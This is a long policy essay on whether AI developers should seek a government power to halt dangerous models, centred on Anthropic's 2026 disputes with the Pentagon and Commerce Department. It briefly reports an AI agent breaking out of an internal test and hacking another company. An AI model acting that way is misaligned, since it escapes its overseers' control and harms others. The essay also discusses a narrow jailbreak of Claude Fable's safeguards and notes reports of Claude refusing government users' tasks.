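# When AI Developers Ask for a Government Power to Halt Dangerous Models: The Risk of Its Misuse

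## What a power to halt AI models is, and how it can go wrong for those who ask for it

A halt power is legal authority for a government to block the release of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or to restrict or withdraw one that people already use. The European Union has such a power in force. In the United States, Congress has so far seen only drafts and bills. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, is one of the companies pressing for such a law.

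An AI developer that believes some future models, its own or a rival's, will be too dangerous to release may want the government to have the power to stop them. But the developer cannot choose the officials who will use that power, and they may be hostile to the company, careless, or unable to judge the evidence. It has to decide whether to ask for the power despite that risk. Anthropic published such a request in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from the company's two newest models.

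### Blocking, withdrawing, stopping and licensing

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A statute needs a more precise definition, so drafters often set a threshold based on the computation used in training. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that use more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The framework concentrates on four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

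A power to block releases lets officials act after a developer has trained a model but before the public gets it. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an essay in favour of this kind of control, argues that it does not interfere with innovation, because the regulator steps in only when the developer wants to make the model broadly available. But a power that begins at release would come too late to stop harm during internal testing. In July 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), an AI agent built on OpenAI's models, one of them still unreleased, broke out of an internal test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

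Withdrawal applies to a model already in use. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, published by the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The American bill that Roll Call described would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for a company that refused. Withdrawal works only while the developer controls the copies. Just Security notes that nobody can take a model back once a company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it learned in training), as the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek did in January 2025.

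Stopping training is more drastic, because it prevents the model from existing. In September 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules (press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

Licensing, which can apply to training or to release, makes a model unlawful until officials approve it, whereas under a power to block, a model is lawful unless they intervene. Incompetence therefore has different effects under the two systems. An agency with too few staff will hold up nearly every model if it has to license them, but will let nearly every model through if it only has a power to block.

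Much then depends on how the law is drafted. A trigger is the finding or event that must occur before officials may use a power. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the trigger in a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October 2026 is an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Discretion is the room a law leaves officials to decide when and against whom to act. The Sanders bill leaves them very wide discretion. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), the head of the new department would have total authority to define which AI counts as "advanced".

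Other provisions limit how long a power lasts or shield it from politics. A provisional order takes effect at once but lapses unless a court upholds it within a set period. A sunset is a date on which a law or power lapses unless the legislature renews it. Insulation protects an agency from later political direction through design features such as fixed terms for officials. Some proposals also rely on an independent evaluator, an outside body with no stake in the developer that tests a model and judges its risk. A federal law may also displace state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption.

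None of these provisions limits the government's existing powers under other laws, such as export control or procurement law, which it could use against an AI model. The Commerce Department, for example, needed no new statute when it acted in June 2026.

### Why a developer would ask

The most obvious reason for a developer to ask for this power is that its rivals may not hold back. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a wide release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Just Security points out that no regulator could have required this, and that the next company might choose differently. The California and New York laws on frontier models require disclosure but don't let regulators halt a deployment. A developer that holds back alone bears all the disadvantages of its caution and may only delay the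 danger until a competitor catches up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, acknowledges that the risks to society depend on the actions of many developers.

A developer may also distrust its own judgement, because the people who decide whether a model is safe work for the company that will earn money by releasing it. Hiring an outside evaluator only partly solves this, since a company can look for the least demanding one, a practice Anthropic's framework calls "evaluator shopping". Voluntary pledges have a similar weakness, because whoever writes one can rewrite it. Anthropic had issued five versions of its own by February 2026. Sanders' office lists past pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause work if safety fell behind, and charges that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour them, though this charge comes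 from politicians promoting a bill.

Only a government can bind every developer at once. Anthropic's *Policy* page gives this as a reason for state involvement, and adds that AI companies should not be the only ones deciding whether their systems are safe. Under a binding rule, the first firm to act cautiously is not at a disadvantage, because its competitors face the same limit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a government power to halt dangerous models in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but he also worried that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to governments or to companies.

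### How the request can go wrong

Hostile use means using a power to punish or weaken a firm for reasons other than the risk the power was meant to address. One alleged example is the Pentagon's 2026 sanctions on Anthropic, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, calls retaliation for the company's refusal to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans.

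Officials may use the power incompetently, without any ill will, by misreading the evidence and halting a safe model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) made this complaint about the June order. It maintained that the government had reacted to a narrow method of bypassing one model's safeguards, and that the method had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

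Officials may also fail to halt a dangerous model while appearing to vouch for it. If an agency can block a release and does not, customers, investors and perhaps courts will be tempted to treat that as approval. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the European AI Office, which gained enforcement powers in August 2026, as a small unit with few qualified evaluators to call on, and warns of paperwork that meets a legal requirement without yielding usable safety information. Anthropic's framework is meant to keep companies from benefiting from such false assurance, since complying with the federal rules would give them no immunity under state law.

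Incumbents may capture the power and use it to keep competitors out. The economist George Stigler observed in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then controlled entry to the American airline business, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Firms that ask for a halt power on safety grounds face a last danger, which is that officials can cite their own warnings against them. A blog post, *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026), quotes David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI adviser, defending the June order by pointing out that Anthropic itself had widely promoted the cyber capabilities of Mythos. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times count in which five of every 1,000 words in Anthropic's public statements that year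 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. The count cannot establish that the warnings caused the order. Still, the danger is hard to avoid, because a developer asking for a halt power has to argue that some models are dangerous, and it knows its own models best.

### Harm to the firm and harm to the public

When a model is halted, its developer loses sales, its valuation falls and some customers do not come back. After the June order, Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) noted that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their most advanced models, and that government restrictions could limit that adoption. The public loses the use of a helpful tool when a model is halted, but if a dangerous model is not halted, people may suffer an accident or attack that a halt would have prevented.

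The developer's loss and the public's loss differ because a company's revenue is a poor measure of its product's value to everyone else. A mistaken halt may cost the developer a fortune but do the public almost no harm if customers can switch to a comparable model the next day. If they can't, the harm to the public may be serious. The think tank CEPA concluded that the June shutdown, meant to stop cyberattacks, hurt the people who defend against them. That conclusion is somewhat at odds with Anthropic's argument that other models could find the same flaws, because the more easily defenders could find a substitute, the less the public lost.

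The power can sometimes fail in ways that benefit a company and harm the public. A developer profits when officials fail to stop its dangerous model, at least until something goes wrong, and an incumbent profits from a captured agency. So a company's anger at a regulator is weak evidence that the regulator has done damage, and its satisfaction is no evidence that the public is safe. Hostile use of the power harms the targeted firm first. It also harms the public if other developers conclude that reporting dangers frankly and refusing official demands are too risky and stop doing either.

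A developer that asks for a halt power on the public's behalf should therefore consider harm to the public first, weighing the disasters the power might prevent against the damage its misuse might do.

### The sceptic's premise

Sceptics doubt that companies reason this way. In October 2025, while still at the White House, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Amodei rejected the charge (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025).

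Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates rather than the public. People usually trace the idea to Stigler's 1971 article, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase there. He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

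Stigler's argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which no private firm has. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes for its product, or fix prices. Stigler thought established firms would often prefer control over entry to subsidies, because subsidies would attract new firms to share them. Voters offer little resistance, because each loses only a small amount and following the issue takes effort. According to ProMarket (2021), the University of Chicago's magazine on competition and regulation, Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that a small group of producers organises more easily than many scattered consumers.

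Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states had placed on trucks by the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroads, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where longer rail hauls made trucks less of a threat to the railroads. They were also looser where the roads were better, as one would expect if states wanted to protect their highways, so public as well as private motives had shaped the rules.

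Later writers have softened the thesis. Another essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. In a reassessment summarised by Conversable Economist (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman holds that rules with real health or safety benefits can still favour large firms, as when established drug companies bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators do.

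Peltzman's version fits the AI case better than Stigler's. Anthropic's proposed thresholds would exempt small developers and cover Anthropic itself, so they seem poorly suited to keeping out start-ups. But a challenger that grew past the thresholds would have to pay for evaluators, security and reports that the incumbents could already afford. Self-interest may well play a part in the request, but that wouldn't make the power a bad one. An industry that tries to capture its regulator may also fail, and Stigler himself accepted that the state may single out an industry and use it for "alien purposes".

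### Why older industries are informative

It is possible to study what second and third generations of officials did with their powers over railroads, aviation, embryo research, chemical plants and tobacco, but not yet what they will do with a power to halt AI models. Stigler could judge the Civil Aeronautics Board on 33 years of decisions, long after its founders had lost any say in what it did.

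Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, but the comparison is weakest on speed. He writes that in four years AI went from barely producing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act. He also expects that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft. An AI agency may have to make its most serious decision before it has any record to learn from.

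The number of firms also differs. The Senate draft of September 2026 would apply to the most advanced models, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as American companies with such models. Stigler found that in industries with many firms, small firms have political influence out of proportion to their size. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. The three AI companies don't have many smaller firms alongside them to exert that influence. They can easily organise to capture a regulator, and an official who wants to hurt one of them can do so with a rule that looks general.

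## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in 2026

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began as a negotiation over contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of the company's two lawsuits, set out this history in her ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

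In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. The department objected to any vendor restricting lawful military uses, and in January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

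Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", then gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

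The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave heavy users such as the Pentagon six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and said that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Within days, agencies including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped using Claude.

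Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. In a staff memo that leaked the following week, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater".

The formal findings came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating: "I think we are very close here."

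### The two procurement laws

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the older one, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010, because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security systems where there is a risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. The secretary must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell committees of Congress which alternatives he considered and why he rejected them. The department's own regulations add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Section 3252 does not cover other agencies, or a contractor's dealings unrelated to those systems.

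The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose main provision is section 4713 of title 41. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sets out the law's terms in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), its ruling in the company's other lawsuit. The act requires similar written findings, but the risk may come from "any person" rather than an adversary. The agency must normally notify the supplier and let it respond before acting, though it can postpone both steps if national security is urgently at stake. Only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that the department chose this rarely used act when it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

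### The damage beyond lost contracts

Most of the threatened damage would have come through other companies. In her first order, in March, Lin wrote that under Hegseth's announcement, for example, a business that used Claude to run its customer-service chatbot could no longer be a defence contractor. She also noted that no domestic company had ever received the designation (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

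Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but an injunction had suspended the measures by then, so the growth is poor evidence of the effect they would have had.

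In court, the government's lawyers retreated from much of what Hegseth had announced. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* lists their concessions, including that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department. The lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the wider boycott. But several law firms had already suggested that contractors reconsider their ties to Anthropic. A contractor that depends on the Pentagon has good reason to obey a threat from the secretary before learning whether it is lawful.

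### The government's case

The government argues that an army cannot rely on a supplier that keeps a say in how it fights. Michael argued in his memorandum that AI models are opaque and easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He later told the court that the company's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Hegseth concluded that the company wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

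Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, made the argument more mildly. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected that a supplier of critical software creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful uses. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly said in a statement carried by the radio station WFMD that the military needs full access to Anthropic's models if it builds them into its sensitive systems.

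The Pentagon had good reasons not to buy Claude. Elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how an army may lawfully fight, and a commander can't plan around software whose maker may object. But these are much weaker reasons for treating Anthropic as a possible saboteur. Anthropic gave the district court unrebutted evidence that it cannot see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before use. The government then stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might hide flaws in a future version. The government conceded that the technology itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its second argument also fits badly with the Pentagon's original demand for a clause permitting all lawful uses, because such a clause would hardly stop a company prepared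 to sabotage its model in secret.

### The rulings

Anthropic filed both suits on 9 March. On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction that stopped the agencies from complying with Trump's order and suspended both Hegseth's boycott and the designation under section 3252. She left the department free to replace Claude by lawful means.

Her injunction did not touch the exclusion under section 4713. The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer responded that the ban still stood. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against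 having courts manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. They agreed to hear the case quickly, with argument on 19 May.

On 27 August the district court gave Anthropic final judgment on nearly all its claims, without a trial. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. Her main evidence was the officials' own conduct. They acted the day after Amodei's statement, and their posts announcing the punishment attacked the company's "arrogance" and rhetoric. Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no notice and no chance to reply before acting.

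Lin also found the designation unlawful under section 3252. She reasoned that a supplier arguing openly over contract terms is not an adversary planning covert sabotage, and that Hegseth had skipped required steps. His letters to Congress did not discuss alternatives, and the risk assessment came not from the under secretary for intelligence but from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. She thought the stated reasons looked like a pretext, partly because Michael had written them one business day after Hegseth announced the result. She rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

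On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covers. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed. Katsas found no due process violation, because the department had notified the company promptly and then let it contest the decision. On free speech, he held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured regulating AI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

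The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different statutes. Lin relied heavily on the word "adversary", which section 4713 does not contain. She was also judging a boycott and a government-wide ban, which are much harder to justify on security grounds than removing Claude from the Pentagon's own systems. But the two courts also read the facts differently. Lin had examined one case in which Claude refused requests, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also noted that Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the overseas operation. Her account of the motive for the wider measures is more convincing, because Trump and Hegseth published their reasons. It is less clear whether the narrower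 exclusion was also a punishment.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the D.C. Circuit's September ruling left contractors less certain of what counts as a supply-chain risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, the date of the latest available report. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. At both sides'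 request, the Ninth Circuit had put the government's appeal against the March injunction on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Lin suspended the broadest measures against Anthropic 27 days after Trump's post and 17 days after the company sued, which was quick relief for a company facing the federal government. By then, agencies had dropped Claude and customers had begun looking for alternatives. As of late November, the courts had given Anthropic no protection against exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. The department had ordered its staff in early March to remove Claude within 180 days, a period that ran out more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. Anthropic also owed part of its success to its opponents' carelessness. If Hegseth had followed the required steps and not voiced his opinion of the company, Lin would have had far fewer grounds for suspending the measures.

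### What Anthropic knew before its request in June

Congress passed both procurement laws before Anthropic existed, and no AI developer had asked for them, so the company could not have prevented their use by staying silent about a government power to halt models. If Lin was right that Anthropic's public criticism provoked the punishment, the company might have fared better by keeping the contract dispute private. The government's lawyers denied this, saying the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private.

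Anthropic also knew, when it asked for a halt power in June, how some of the officials likely to hold that power regarded it. Trump had called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. In his leaked memo, Amodei had told staff that the Pentagon disfavoured the company partly because it supported AI regulation. Other officials were friendlier. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it, according to news reports. Lin took this as evidence that the government did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. With officials divided, Anthropic could not predict which of them would decide about its models.

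The procurement laws did not cover most of Anthropic's market. Even if the Pentagon had won every point it still defended in court, Anthropic could have kept selling Claude to private customers for work unrelated to the government. A halt power would have let the same officials take a model away from all of those customers.

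## Anthropic's request for a halt power in June 2026 and the order that followed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable was a version of a stronger model, Mythos 5, with added safeguards to stop people from using it for cyberattacks and other harm. On 10 June the company published its request for a government power to halt dangerous models, in Amodei's essay and in the longer *Advanced AI Framework*. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to either model, and the company shut both down for everyone.

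### What Anthropic proposed

Anthropic had previously supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become dangerous but could not tell how, and feared that early rules would burden developers while missing the real risks. He decided that binding rules were now needed because of Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability had alarmed governments that spring. He proposed a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which developers would put frontier models through technical tests and audits, and the government would block or reverse the release of a model that fell short.

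The framework would require developers above its computing and financial thresholds to test their models for the four listed risks, from biological weapons to automated research, and to publish a report on those risks at least every six months. Each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report, examine the company's most capable models and publish a separate opinion.

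A government agency could act against a developer that committed one of four violations:

- It had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- Its evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- Its evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- Its own risk assessment, or the evaluator's, found that a model in use posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

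The agency could then seek fines or bar the developer from deploying further covered models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic also suggested safeguards against overreach. Legislators could require the agency to seek any remedy in court instead of imposing it directly. If a catastrophe was imminent, the agency could issue a provisional order first and go to court afterwards. Legislators could also allow the agency to act only on one of the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk. And they could require it to hold equally capable models to the same standard, with an expedited court review for any developer that objected.

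Forbidding the agency to make its own risk assessments would still leave officials to decide whether an evaluator was qualified and had enough time. The framework would let them judge qualifications case by case, without a licensing system or fixed standards. An agency that wanted to stop a company's next model could therefore find fault with the evaluator without having to argue that the model was dangerous.

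Anthropic offered the remedies and safeguards as options that legislators could combine as they liked, and added that legislators might start with a lighter system. Amodei was firmer in his essay, writing that there "must be protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A legislature could claim to have followed the framework even if it created the power without the safeguards, but doing so would go against Amodei's essay.

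### A voluntary scheme that had not yet begun

The Trump administration had just adopted a much milder policy. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies to set up a scheme to test frontier models before release. Developers could choose to give the government access up to 30 days in advance and work with officials to pick "trusted partners" for early use. Amodei welcomed the order as a small step towards a larger government role.

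Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the scheme authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had briefly served in the administration, quotes this limit in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. The agencies had not yet set up the scheme when Anthropic released Fable a week later. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and that nobody had objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

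### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concern himself, and that the government may have asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning.

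Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unspecified "national security threat". Amodei argued in calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow. Politico reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

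Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Until further notice, it required the company to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter, which News Times carried as *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The department also threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

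The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it had cut off everyone's access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case in a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduced and answered point by point. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the bypass, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. He argued that Fable was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, people who should never have Mythos's cyber capabilities would get them. He therefore held Anthropic responsible for repairing any weakness, "big or small". He said the administration had acted reluctantly, wanted Fable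 back on the market as soon as possible, and was not continuing the Pentagon's quarrel with the company.

A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

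Anthropic's defence depended on the difference between a narrow bypass, which gets a model to do a few things it should refuse, and a universal one, which defeats its safeguards across the board. Anthropic said that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the release, and that none had found a universal bypass. The company thought that no developer could yet make a model immune to every attack, so it had tried to keep bypasses narrow or hard to develop and to catch attackers through monitoring. It kept customers' data for 30 days for this monitoring, though some customers disliked this. It believed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with this kind of weakness, new releases would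 stop across the industry.

The two sides disagreed partly because Anthropic judged the bypass by what the researchers had obtained with it, which it considered trivial, while Sacks judged it by what someone might obtain if the safeguards failed more widely. A comparison with GPT-5.5 does not resolve Sacks's worry, because the administration believed Mythos was more capable than any other model on the market. But his worry justifies a recall only if someone could plausibly widen the bypass, and he offered no evidence that anyone could.

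Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. The researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders of a system need to ask. Moussouris was not neutral, since Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, but she had at least seen the evidence. But Amazon had invested in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Thezvi also points out that, according to Fable's own model card, the British institute had demonstrated a substantial bypass and was making progress towards a universal one.

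In July Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, S&P Global (2026) reported. He did not describe any findings. On the public evidence, Anthropic had the better argument about how serious the bypass was, but a government's case will usually look weak in public when it relies on secret evidence.

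### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations, and Anthropic's foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 without a licence, but Fable stayed offline. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited the company with "significant progress" and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

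Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to DW, he gave as his reasons that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

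Anthropic thus accepted duties covering models it had not yet built, although Congress had passed no law requiring them. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that another developer, at the government's request, limited the 26 June release of its new models to a small group of partners. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. That threat made the formally voluntary scheme mandatory in practice.

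### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Kessler's agency, privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public comment period. BIS had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler said BIS did not need their approval to send the letter.

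The letter cited two legal grounds. The first, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations (title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for fearing this. But the firm knows of no precedent for using the rule to demand a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

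Lutnick also relied on section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him whether the department had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that they understood section 4817 to require before the department controlled the models as emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later answered that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

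A harder problem for the government was that most of Anthropic's customers never receive the model. The "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign employee the model's weights would probably count. But a customer sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked the power.

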